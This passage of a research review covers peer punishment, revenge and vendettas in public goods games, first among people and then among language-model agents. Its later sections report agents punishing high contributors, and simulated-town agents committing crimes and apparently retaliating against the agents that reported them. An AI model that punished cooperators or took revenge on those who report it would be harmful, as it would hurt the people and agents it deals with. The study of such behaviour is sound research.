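The rules may account for some of the remaining difference. In the groups, a player could punish for as little as 10 cents, while in the pairs the only punishment cost 50 cents and took 1.50 euros from the target. The pairs also cooperated about 80% of the time, so they had less to punish. There may also be a real difference between pairs and groups, because a player in a pair can penalise a free-rider by refusing to cooperate next time, without harming anybody else. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015),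 in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, found that in repeated two-player games, punishment sometimes made the partner more likely to both defect and retaliate.

How often a first punishment led to a vendetta depended on who had contributed. When a contributor punished a non-contributor, a vendetta followed in 23% of 106 cases. When a non-contributor punished a contributor, or when both had made the same choice, one followed about half the time. One explanation is that people accept a fine they think they deserve and resent one they don't. Another is that people who punish contributors are more aggressive than people who punish free-riders, and readier to punish again when the target retaliates. This would also produce more vendettas, because Fehl and colleagues count a vendetta only when the first player punishes twice.

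*Normative conflicts and feuds*, by Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening, reports another experiment, which provides evidence that unclear rules cause feuds. The experimenters had some players benefit more than others from the common project, so one player may reasonably think that everybody should contribute the same amount, while another thinks that those who gain more should give more. Punishment was much more likely to start a feud when the players had such grounds to disagree. Because the experimenters created the disagreement, differences in how aggressive the first punishers were are a less likely explanation.

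The reasons for punishing also changed as a quarrel went on. In the first punishment round of Fehl's groups, contributors spent the most on punishing non-contributors. By the fourth round, contributors no longer punished people more for failing to contribute, but they still punished people more if those people had just punished them.

Larger fines drew larger fines in return, though usually not in proportion. Fehl and colleagues' fitted equations imply that a typical player answered a fine of 1 unit with one of about half a unit, and a fine of 10 units with one of between 1.5 and 5.5 units. Most vendettas therefore did not become steadily more severe. Vendettas lasted 3.9 rounds on average, and 46% of them stopped only because the experiment allowed no more punishment.

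Vendettas were common here but rare in Nikiforakis and Engelmann's experiment. Fehl and colleagues point out that players in the earlier experiment could spend all their remaining money on one strike, so anyone who started a quarrel risked devastating retaliation. In their own experiment, a player could take at most 3 euros from another in a single round. Capping each penalty limits the harm from one strike, but it may also make people less afraid to start a vendetta.

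### Anger and calculation

Numbers alone cannot show why someone struck back, so Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, had teams discuss their decisions. They recruited 336 students at the University of York. Some played individually, while others formed teams of three that acted as a single player. Before each decision, team members had one minute to talk in an online chat, and the median of their three choices became the team's choice. Two coders then read the conversations independently and marked the motives they found.

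Teams behaved much like individuals. For both, the option to punish raised contributions modestly, but the increase was not statistically significant. Emotion, such as anger at the team that had punished them, was the only motive that reliably predicted counter-punishment. Emotion also predicted the first round of punishment, as did a wish to punish teams that had contributed less than average.

People may still retaliate partly out of calculation. Nikiforakis concluded that counter-punishment came partly from strategy and partly from a desire to reciprocate. Kamei and Tabero kept only the motives that their two coders identified with reasonable agreement, so they may have missed a motive that people rarely put into words. Revenge taken in anger can also protect a player who didn't plan it for that purpose. In Rennes, heavy punishers who suffered revenge punished less in the next round, which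 gave the players who retaliated some protection.

The York players retaliated even against people who had punished them for good reason. People who had punished a below-average contributor lost 1.9 points on average to counter-punishment, and those who had punished somebody else lost 2.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This seems to conflict with Fehl's finding that justified punishment seldom led to a vendetta, but both can be true because York players could not respond to counter-punishment. People may retaliate about equally against deserved and undeserved punishment, and the difference in vendettas may arise when the original punisher decides whether to respond.

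### Why people punish those who contribute

In Fehl's groups, 68 of the 174 punishments in the opening round (39%) were antisocial. In 26 of these, the target had contributed but the punisher had not. In the other 42, both had made the same choice.

Antisocial punishment, in which people punish high contributors, is much more common in some places than in others. *Antisocial punishment across societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) compared students playing the same game in 16 cities, including Boston, Melbourne, Athens and Muscat. In some cities, players punished almost only low contributors. In others, they punished high contributors as heavily as low ones, and in some of those cities punishment didn't raise contributions. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of acts such as tax evasion and fare-dodging.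 A correlation across 16 groups of students can't show what causes what, but the variation between cities is a good reason not to assume that one laboratory's results hold for people everywhere.

One explanation is revenge. A free-rider who receives an anonymous fine may guess that a high contributor sent it, and punish the most likely one in return. In the No Revenge version of the Rennes experiment, players could see who had punished others but not who had punished them. Denant-Boemont and colleagues found that players tended to punish the people who had punished others most, who were also more likely to have punished them.

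Revenge can't explain all punishment. The 68 cases in Fehl's experiment occurred in the first punishment round between people who had not met before, so the targets had done nothing to provoke revenge. At most, some players were punishing someone new because of an old grievance against someone else.

A second explanation is that people dislike those who outdo them. In 2010, Parks and Stone reported in *The Desire to Expel Unselfish Members from the Group* that people wanted to remove not only selfish members but also a member who gave a lot and took little. Some thought this person set a standard that made everyone else look bad, and others thought the person was breaking the group's rules. The study measured whom people wanted to exclude, so it shows the resentment clearly but not how much they would give up to act on it.

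People may also punish to get ahead of a rival, since a fine usually costs them less than it costs the target. In *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions* (2005), Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher tested this by making punishment cost both players the same amount, so that it could no longer change the gap between them. Free-riders then stopped punishing contributors, while contributors spent even more on punishing free-riders. This is strong evidence that the free-riders had been punishing to get ahead, because revenge or resentment should have led to at least some punishment even at the new price.

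People care most about rank when something depends on it. Pleasant and Barclay's *Why Hate the Good Guy?* (2018) describes a public goods game in which some players knew that another person would later choose a partner from among them. These players punished high contributors more than players without such competition did. People can compete to be chosen by being generous or by making their generous rivals less generous, and some did the latter.

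Hiding who punished whom would prevent players from targeting revenge at whoever punished them, but it might increase attacks on innocent suspects, and it would not reduce punishment driven by rivalry. Making the punisher lose as much as the target would remove much of the reason to punish for rank, but an angry player might punish anyway.

### Can selection favour antisocial punishment?

Researchers use evolutionary models to study which strategies spread if individuals tend to copy those who earn more. In several early models, punishment promoted cooperation, but only free-riders could be punished. Rand and Nowak removed this restriction in *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games* (2011).

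Some players in the game contribute, some free-ride, and some opt out, taking a small fixed payoff instead of joining the project. Without punishment, these behaviours replace one another in a cycle. Free-riders do well among contributors, but once free-riders are common, the project is worth little and opting out gives a higher payoff. Once most people have opted out, a small group of contributors can do well again.

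If only contributors can punish, and they can punish only free-riders, punishment breaks the cycle at the point where free-riders would take over. Rand and Nowak let all three kinds of player (contributors, free-riders and those who opt out) punish any kind, which gives 24 possible strategies. Free-riders can then protect themselves by punishing those who opt out, and those who opt out can protect themselves by punishing contributors, so contributors lose their advantage. In this model, punishment no longer increases cooperation, and selection favours substantial antisocial punishment under a wide range of conditions.

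Hauser, Nowak and Rand extended this result in 2014, in *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics when anti-social punishment is possible*. Other researchers had argued that punishment could succeed if people often tried new strategies at random, because some would always punish free-riders. But random experimentation also leads some people to punish contributors. In the four-player game with 20 tokens, contributing everything costs a player 12 tokens compared with giving nothing. If random punishers take an average of 15 tokens from each free-rider, contributing becomes better by 3 tokens. If others also take 15 tokens from each contributor, free-riding is again better by 12, and everyone has fewer tokens than without punishment.

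This conclusion depends on the two kinds of punishment being equally common. In the York experiment, first-stage punishment took about five times as much from players who had contributed less than average as from the others. When people are this selective, the two effects do not cancel. The models' assumption is much closer to the truth in the cities where Herrmann and colleagues found that players punished high and low contributors about equally.

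### Restraint and its price

Most people in these experiments showed some restraint. About three-quarters of the fines in Nikiforakis's experiment drew no retaliation, and lasting feuds broke out in only two of the ten open groups in Melbourne. People also seem to learn to retaliate less, as the share of punishers who retaliated in Fehl and colleagues' groups fell from 80% the first time they played to 42% the third time. Players who never took part in a vendetta finished with about 17 euros on average, compared with 10 for those who did.

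Vendettas did not always destroy cooperation. In the same groups, the share of players who contributed rose from 48% to 72%, even though the average group had about one vendetta each time it played. Fehl and colleagues think that the opening punishments, which fell most heavily on free-riders, were enough to encourage contributions in the next game. Moving players to new groups after each game probably also helped, because they could not continue their quarrels.

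But people can show restraint at two points, with opposite effects on the norm. A player who accepts a fine without retaliating lowers b, so the quarrel fades and the fine can still enforce the norm. A player who doesn't fine a free-rider for fear of retaliation lowers u, the amount of fresh punishment, which also prevents a quarrel but lets the free-riding continue. Much of the restraint in Nikiforakis's sessions, and in his later experiment with Engelmann, was of the second kind. Engelmann and Nikiforakis also cite a field experiment in which fear of counter-punishment was an important reason people did not punish strangers who broke a norm.

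Fehl and colleagues suggest that the same fear could help by discouraging antisocial punishment, since unjustified punishments so often led to damaging vendettas. The York results are less encouraging, because players who punished for good reason suffered about as much counter-punishment as those who punished without good reason. Fear of counter-punishment would then suppress both kinds of punishment, and a group where useful punishment is more common would lose more of it than of the harmful kind.

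Some players waited to punish until the last round, when nobody could reply. After Fehl's players had seen that each game had five punishment rounds, about ten of the 96 spent heavily in the fifth to take revenge for earlier fines. A group that looked calm in rounds 2 to 4 could therefore contain players who were waiting for round 5. Counting only feuds would also have made Nikiforakis's groups look peaceful in their last rounds, when there were few fines and few replies, even though most players had stopped contributing.

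## Do language-model agents punish, and do they strike back?

Language-model agents punish when a game allows it, though some models punish much more readily than others. It is much less clear whether they strike back at agents that punish them, because most experiments so far hid who had punished whom or gave the punished agent no chance to respond. Those experiments also used models much less capable than those of late 2026.

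### Rewards and fines in one game

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a public goods experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran with people in 2006. Seven agents, all running the same model, played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first joined either a group whose members could sanction one another or one whose members could not, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's project, which had the usual multiplier of 1.6.

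Every agent also got a second set of 20 tokens each round. In the group with sanctions, agents could spend these to reward or punish each other. A token spent on a reward gave the target 1 token, and a token spent on punishment took away 3. Rewards therefore only moved tokens between agents, while each token spent on punishment destroyed 4, including the one spent. Without punishment, every agent would earn 52 tokens a round if all contributed fully and 40 if none contributed.

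Four of the models were conventional, and the rest were early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The low, medium and high versions of o3-mini differ in how much they reason.

| Player | Contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishment-to-reward ratio | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 study) | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
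| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

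Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the models into four patterns. The conventional models became more cooperative over time. The o1-mini agents left the group that had sanctions, and their contributions eventually fell to zero. o3-mini at the low and medium settings kept contributing about the same amount whatever happened. o1-preview and o3-mini at the high setting swung between cooperating and free-riding, but the researchers ran each of these only once because of the expense, and ran the others five times.

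Every model rewarded more than it punished, whereas people did the opposite. But a model with a low ratio of punishment to reward may still have punished often. Rewards cancel out across the seven agents, so the rules imply that average earnings equal 40 + 0.6 × contribution − 4 × punishment points given per agent. By this calculation, GPT-4o agents gave almost no punishment. Llama agents gave about 1 point each per round, slightly more than the 0.9 points for o1-mini, although Llama's ratio was a tenth of o1-mini's. The Llama agents must have been giving away most of their second 20 tokens as rewards. By the same calculation, agents using o3-mini on its high setting gave about 2.6 points each, which left them poorer than if nobody had contributed or punished.

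It is also doubtful that fear of fines kept the Llama agents contributing. In single runs, the researchers first cut the effect of a punishment point from 3 tokens to 1, then restored it and tripled the price of a point. Llama's average contribution changed by less than a quarter of a token each time.

The agents gave a reason for each decision, and GPT-4o classified the reasons. In the conventional models, 31% of the reasons for rewards and punishments involved avoiding retaliation or punishment. This resembles the fear of revenge that made people hold back in open games. However, a model may write about retaliation only because human texts about such games do. *In Search of Machine Normativity* makes a similar point about prompts that begin by announcing a public goods game, which a model probably recognises from its training data. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested a prompt that described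 a community project instead. Llama contributed as much as before, but o1-mini's share of free-riding choices fell from 69% to 46%.

Agents also seem reluctant to choose peer punishment when they write their own rules. *Internal vs. External* (2026) reports 30 runs in which agents discussed how to govern themselves in three environments. They never proposed that one agent should give up resources to punish another. Many of their rules included penalties, but left enforcement to an overseer or the simulation software. An evolutionary search for good rules did produce peer punishment. In Ye and Steinhardt's setup, agents could report one another, and the only sanction was removal, which left the punished agent unable to retaliate. Reports were voluntary and sparse, so many violations may have gone unreported.

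Models differ in how readily they punish. *In Search of Machine Normativity* cites an earlier experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents used costly punishment sparingly and scored somewhat higher when they had the option. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents in the same experiment punished too much and lost resources.

### Punishing on behalf of others

In a third-party punishment game, an uninvolved observer can pay to punish someone for treating another person unfairly. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, gave this task to five models and 54 people. One player proposed how to divide $30 with another. The observer could accept the split and keep a $10 payment, or give up part of the $10 to reduce the proposer's earnings to zero.

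DeepSeek-V3 punished the most, and the price of punishing made little difference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o punished unfair splits and left fair ones alone, much as people did. A small Llama model punished often but distinguished less between fair and unfair splits, and a small Qwen 2.5 model rarely punished at all.

In *Outraged AI*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran nearly the same game on a much larger scale. They compared 1,017 people with 1,017 agents from each of four models, and each agent's prompt described one person's age, gender and personality scores. The splits ranged from 15–15 to 20–10, and punishing took between 0 and 9 of the observer's 10 points.

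People punished more as the split became more unequal, and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment rate jumped as soon as the split reached 16–14 and then stayed roughly level. The price affected the models less than it affected people, though it affected the reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, more than the others. GPT-3.5 punished more when the price was higher. Zhou and colleagues had found GPT-3.5 fairly close to people. The two studies share authors and a task, so small differences in set-up seem able to change the result for a given model.

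Wu and colleagues also asked people and agents to rate how pleasant and how intense their feelings were after seeing each split. Both people and models punished more when they had to give these ratings, and the increase was larger in three of the four models than in people. A model's rating is not evidence that it feels anything. To check that the rating grid itself wasn't responsible, the researchers had other people solve sums on the same grid, and these people punished less. The main results give this comparison only for people, so some of the increase in the models could come from the extra text in the prompt.

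A language model that treats a 16–14 split almost like a 20–10 split punishes minor offences nearly as often as serious ones. In the two-agent model, this raises u, the sanctions that agents impose without having suffered any themselves. The game cannot measure b, the response to sanctions received, because the proposer could not strike back and every trial involved new players. If agents reacted in a similarly abrupt way to sanctions against themselves, b could be above 1 for small sanctions. Every penalty was also severe, because an observer who objected to a 16–14 split could only take all 16 points or do nothing.

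### Punishing those who contribute

Some language models punish high contributors, as people do in some cities. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), in the standard four-player public goods game. Groups stayed together for ten rounds. In the version with punishment, each agent could assign up to 10 points to each of the other members, at the usual one-to-three rate.

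The targeting slope in the table is the amount of extra punishment an agent received for each additional token it had contributed. A positive slope means high contributors received more punishment. The last column is the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next.

| Parameters | Final contribution, without → with punishment | Targeting slope, round 1 | Targeting slope, all rounds | Correlation, received → given next |
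|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 → 9.5 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 → 10.8 | 1.41 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 → 9.1 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 → 13.6 | −0.54 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 → 10.3 | 1.04 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 → 7.5 | −0.30 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

The option to punish slightly lowered final contributions at every model size. In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, the option raised contributions by about 12 tokens. Punishment of high contributors can't fully explain the decline, because the 3-billion-parameter model had the largest drop but showed almost no tendency to target either high or low contributors.

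The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models punished high contributors more from the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge. Teo calls this reflexive. Small models may have assigned more points to members with larger numbers next to their names. The 7-billion model doesn't fit this explanation well, since it punished low contributors more in round 1 but high contributors more over the whole game.

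The targeting results are also fragile. Teo tried four names for the same penalty (punishment, deduction, fee and points), and the slope changed substantially with the name. Teo says the finding needs replication. Final contributions also changed, though not in any consistent order. The 14-billion-parameter model ended at 10.7 tokens with "punishment" and 5.9 with "points". Zhou and colleagues' small Qwen model was unusual in rarely punishing, which is another reason not to assume that other models would behave like Teo's.

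Larger models can also lose a lot to punishment. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, put four different models together in a ten-round public goods game with punishment. Letting the agents exchange messages raised the contribution rate from 48% to 71% but lowered average payoffs from 184.4 to 127.5. Higher contributions increase what the group earns, so the loss must have come from punishment. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents that signalled an intention to cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the game multiplied contributions by 4 instead of 1.6, messages raised payoffs from 457.9 to 480, and every agent contributed everything.

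In the same experiments, one agent fined a player who had contributed 10 tokens when others had contributed between 12 and 15. The agent's prompt contained lessons that another model had written after an earlier game, and the agent cited them as support for immediate punishment.

### What hidden identities conceal

Teo concludes from the near-zero correlations that the models did not retaliate, but the prompts made this result almost inevitable. When an agent decided whom to punish, its prompt listed each member's contribution in the current round and stated that targets would not know who had punished them. It contained nothing about earlier rounds or about points the agent had received. Unlike people, these models retain nothing between prompts, so an agent that had just lost 30 tokens to fines had no more reason to punish than one that had lost nothing.

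A further problem with the correlations is that a program read the number of points from each agent's reply and recorded zero whenever it could not find one. If these failures occurred at random, they would pull any real correlation towards zero, though Teo argues that they barely affect the correlations.

The agents in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment had more information. Each saw its own last five rounds, including the punishment it had received, the punishment it had given and its reasons. But the program gave the other agents new numbers every round. An agent could see that another agent had fined it, but could not find out which one or track it into the next round.

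This rules out a lasting feud with a known opponent, but not every form of revenge. An agent could have guessed who fined it, as players in Rennes seem to have done, or punished whoever was available. Either response would make agents punish more after being fined. The researchers did not report whether they did, although the set-up would allow that comparison, or whether agents punished more after reading about their own past punishments.

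*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a setting where feuds could develop. Ten agents played villagers who fished from a shared lake, where the remaining fish bred between rounds. The agents proposed and voted on a community policy, and in each round an agent could name one villager to punish for violating the agents' standards. Villagers appear to have kept the same ID numbers, because one community's policy gave priority to villagers 0 and 5. But the punishment prompt described only the villagers' fishing effort and total payoffs, not who had punished whom.

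Gupta and colleagues showed that cooperation declined quickly when they switched off punishment after 15 rounds, but they used simple programs that followed fixed rules. For the language models, they varied whether agents could learn from successful neighbours and whether they could vote, and measured how long each community survived. They did not report how often the models punished. Survival time is an ambiguous measure of punishment because a short run could be due to overfishing or to excessive punishment. A run ended when the fish ran out or when the first villager starved, and a fine could help starve a villager by reducing its payoff.

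None of these experiments can therefore rule out vendettas among language-model agents. They also give little basis for predicting what current models would do, because their results conflict on how behavior changes with capability. In Guzman Piedrahita's game, the early reasoning models cooperated less than the conventional ones. In Wu's game, the reasoning models behaved more like people. In Teo's game, only the largest model punished low contributors more over the whole game.

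A better test would let agents keep their names, show each agent who had fined it, and allow several replies. Experimenters would also need to impose some of the first fines at random, in another agent's name. Otherwise an agent that punishes a lot might also be fined often for its behaviour, and it would look retaliatory even if it never responded to a fine. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes a public goods framework in which experimenters can vary how visible punishment is, so they could run the same agents with and without anonymity.

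### Agents that know their opponents

Agents have shown some signs of retaliating when they can identify their opponents. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a game in which two agents each choose a quantity, and the more one chooses, the less the other earns. Their combined earnings are highest when each chooses 3.75. In round 6, the experimenters made one agent's opponent raise its quantity to 5.625, and the agent responded with 5. In round 7, the opponent cut its quantity to 2.5 as an apology, and the agent returned to 3.75.

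Most of that response would have made sense without any wish to punish. The agent's profit peaks where 15 − 2x − 5.625 = 0, so its most profitable reply was about 4.69. Only the remaining 0.31, up to 5, reduced the agent's own profit as well as the opponent's. Even that may not have been retaliation, because 5 is also the game's standard equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing its quantity alone. The return to 3.75 is more hopeful, since it shows that an agent can resume cooperating after a single conciliatory move.

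Alternatively, agents may attack punishers because they regard punishment itself as an offence. Horiguchi and colleagues, whose prompts made the agents vengeful, attribute the attacks on punishers in their simulations to other agents judging such punishment to be "behavior that disrupted order". Each side in such a quarrel could treat its own penalties as norm enforcement.

The newest evidence comes from a simulated town where named agents meet repeatedly. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which agents can talk, work and vote, but also steal, set fires and punch one another. All the agents ran on a Grok model because Grok agents had been the most violent in the original. The researchers added sanctions for offenders, and in one of their studies agents could report a crime from anywhere in town.

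In that study, one agent, whose prompt encouraged conflict, committed between 86% and 100% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The sanctions did not change sanctioned agents' behavior. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also report that offenders later targeted the agents that had reported them, and describe this as retribution.

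This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing language-model agents taking revenge on enforcers. But victims are often the ones who report crimes, and an aggressive agent may attack the same victims again whether or not they reported the first attack. Comparing victims who reported a crime with those who did not would help separate retribution from repeat attacks. The prompt also encouraged conflict, so it is hard to say how an ordinary agent would respond to being reported.

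In another of the town studies, three organisations each owned some of the agents, and one ran the central system that judged reports. When that organisation cheated, the system upheld all 55 of its false reports and rejected all 42 complaints against its agents. The wronged agents did not strike back, and nobody proposed removing any of the cheating organisation's agents, although the rules allowed both. The wronged agents kept filing complaints that the system rejected, so they may not have recognised that it was biased against them.

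## Does a longer memory make agents less forgiving?

A longer memory often makes agents less forgiving in repeated games, although the effect differs greatly between models and between games. In most of the experiments so far, agents saw little of the past. Guzman Piedrahita's agents, for example, saw only their last five rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed agents between 0 and 80 past rounds. Cooperation usually peaked when agents saw five rounds or fewer, then fell as the history grew.

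### Four games with up to 80 rounds of history

Liu and colleagues tested seven models at nine history lengths in four games, running each combination three times. In each run, two or three copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds. The prompt listed every player's moves in the visible rounds, gave the chance of another round as 99%, and instructed the agent to maximise its total long-run payoff. Agents reasoned in writing before each move.

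In the prisoner's dilemma, both players earned 200 points if they cooperated and 100 if they defected, while a lone defector earned 300 and left the other with nothing. In the public goods game, three players each kept or contributed one point, and contributions were multiplied by 1.5. In the trust game, players earned 10 points each if both cooperated and 4 each if both defected, but a player in one of the two roles could earn 20 by defecting on a cooperative partner. In the traveler's dilemma, each player claimed between 2 and 5 points, and both received the lower claim. If the claims differed, the lower claimant gained 2 extra points and the other lost 2. Cooperating meant claiming 5, even though a player could earn 6 by claiming 4 when the other claimed 5.

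The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves in six of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 25.9 | 88.9 | 50.2 | 34.7 | 61.9 | 8.0 |
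| Llama-4-Scout-17B, public goods | 3.8 | 82.6 | 71.3 | 63.1 | 64.5 | 45.8 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 39.3 | 37.6 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Cooperation fell with longer history in 18 of the 28 combinations. In 16 of those, it dropped by more than 10 percentage points between lengths 2 and 80. The other two both involved Mistral-7B, whose cooperation in the trust game fell by only 3 points. Even a short history could reduce cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 84.9% with three visible rounds to 36.2% with five. But that game was the least affected overall, since five of the seven models almost always cooperated at every length above zero.

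Liu and colleagues call the remaining ten combinations immune. In eight of these, agents with 80 visible rounds cooperated on almost every move, so their records contained almost nothing to forgive. In the two-agent model, a system with no new provocation (u = 0) stays peaceful whatever its gain. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B provides better evidence of forgiveness, because about 2% of its moves in the public goods game with 80 visible rounds were defections. One of its agents noted that players had deviated in some of those rounds, but kept contributing because most rounds had been cooperative.

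Liu and colleagues attribute the declines to defections that remain visible in the prompt. A defection stays there for two rounds at length 2 and for 80 rounds at length 80, and every retaliation adds another. In the trust game, a Gemma-3-12B agent with two visible rounds switched to cooperation to break a pattern of defection. With 80 visible rounds, the same model was still defecting in round 256, on the grounds that its partner always defected. Gemma's average earnings fell from 8.6 points a round at length 2 to 5.2 at length 80.

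This resembles the two-agent model, in which a longer log raises the gain if each entry keeps the same weight. The agents may also be making a reasonable inference. An agent that has seen its partner defect 80 times in a row has good reason to expect another defection, while an agent that sees only two rounds may try again because it doesn't know how often trying has failed. The prompts listed both players' moves, so the declines do not show whether agents were responding to their partners' past actions or to their own.

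### Pairing long memories with short ones

When both players have long memories, it is hard to tell which one is prolonging a conflict, so Liu and colleagues paired an agent that saw 2 rounds of history with one that saw 80. In the trust game, the long-memory agent cooperated less than its partner in all five models tested. With Llama-4-Scout, the long-memory agent cooperated 4% of the time and the short-memory agent 32%. With GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 5% and 22%.

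The short-memory agent was always Player 1, and the trust game's two roles have different payoffs, so some of the gap could come from the role rather than from memory length. This doesn't affect the results for pairs as a whole. Llama-4-Scout pairs cooperated 45% of the time when both memories were short, 18% when one was long, and 2% when both were long.

Groups of three in the public goods game gave less consistent results. With GPT-OSS-20B, cooperation fell from 47% when all three agents had short memories to 28% when one had a long memory and 16% when two did. In the groups with two long-memory agents, the short-memory agent contributed 38% of the time, compared with 5% for the other two. But with Llama-4-Scout, groups with mixed memories contributed more than groups with only short ones (about 90% compared with 83%). Liu and colleagues describe distrust as contagious, which fits the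 GPT-OSS-20B results much better than the Llama-4-Scout results.

Three runs per combination are also too few to estimate some of these numbers precisely. In Liu and colleagues' main results, GPT-OSS-20B groups with three long memories have a contribution rate of 5%, but in the mixed-memory comparison the rate is 21%, with a standard deviation of 22.

### Inventing a cooperative past

A long prompt might reduce cooperation simply because the model handles long texts badly. To check this, Liu and colleagues kept the trust game's history at 80 rounds and left the most recent rounds unchanged, but replaced the older ones with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated.

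| Cooperation (%) | Only 2 rounds visible | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | 40 invented, 40 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 97.4 | 31.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0 | 2.2 | 87.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 84.0 | 10.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 45.4 | 28.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 36.3 | 13.5 |

Cooperation rose in all five models, and rose greatly in three. Length alone therefore cannot explain the collapse, which must depend heavily on what the record contains.

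The invented records also raised cooperation above the level that agents reached when they could see only two rounds. Removing grudges should only have restored cooperation to about that level, so the long record of good behaviour itself made agents more cooperative. The agents may have been copying the dominant pattern in the prompt, or they may have concluded that a partner with such a good record was worth trusting. In either case, longer memory made agents follow the record more closely, which made them less forgiving when the record was bad.

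Replacing half of the history had much less effect. With 40 invented rounds, Gemma cooperated barely more than with none. Defections may carry more weight than cooperation. But the real rounds were always the most recent, so Gemma may just have paid more attention to recent rounds. Shuffling the rounds would help distinguish these explanations.

In the traveler's dilemma, Liu and colleagues also tried invented histories that mixed mutual high claims with mutual low ones, in the proportions seen in actual play. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time after an entirely cooperative invented history and 3% after a mixed one. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout stayed near 100% with both. If the researchers took the proportions from each model's own games, the two Llama models saw almost no low claims, so their steady cooperation would be weak evidence of resilience.

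### Removing the written reasoning

Liu and colleagues then told agents to give only their move, with no explanation. In the trust game at length 80, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% with it. In the traveler's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated 85.2% of the time without written reasoning and 8.0% with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents use much of their written reasoning to list past defections, which makes defection easier to justify.

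These are the most extreme cases, since the researchers highlighted the game in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation the most. Across all 28 combinations at length 80, cooperation was higher without written reasoning in 17, the same in seven and lower in four. In the public goods game, Gemma contributed 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

When models were told to answer without reasoning, their cooperation often still fell as memory grew longer. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation fell from 90.6% at a memory length of 2 to 1.6% at a length of 80. The two GPT-OSS models normally reason before they answer, so the instruction may not have entirely stopped them from reasoning. Llama-4-Scout's cooperation also fell in the same game, from 42.7% to 10.2%.

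Llama-3.3-70B agents that cooperated on every move never had a defection to overlook, so constant cooperation is not a sign of forgiveness either. Several of the results without reasoning also change abruptly at length 3 and at no other length. For example, Gemma's contributions in the public goods game jumped from 0% at length 2 to 79% at length 3 and returned to 0% at length 5. Neither memory nor reasoning readily explains such a jump, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the invented histories.

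### Less talk of cooperation, little more of betrayal

Agents' reasoning mostly did not become more hostile with longer memory, which suggests that long memory does not make them vengeful. Liu and colleagues counted cooperative words such as "trust" and "mutual", and defensive words such as "betray" and "risk", in more than 378,000 pieces of reasoning. All five models in this comparison used fewer cooperative words at memory length 80 than at length 2, but only Llama-4-Scout used more defensive ones. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperative words fell from 35.6 to 15.3 per thousand, and its defensive words fell slightly, from 14.4 to 12.9.

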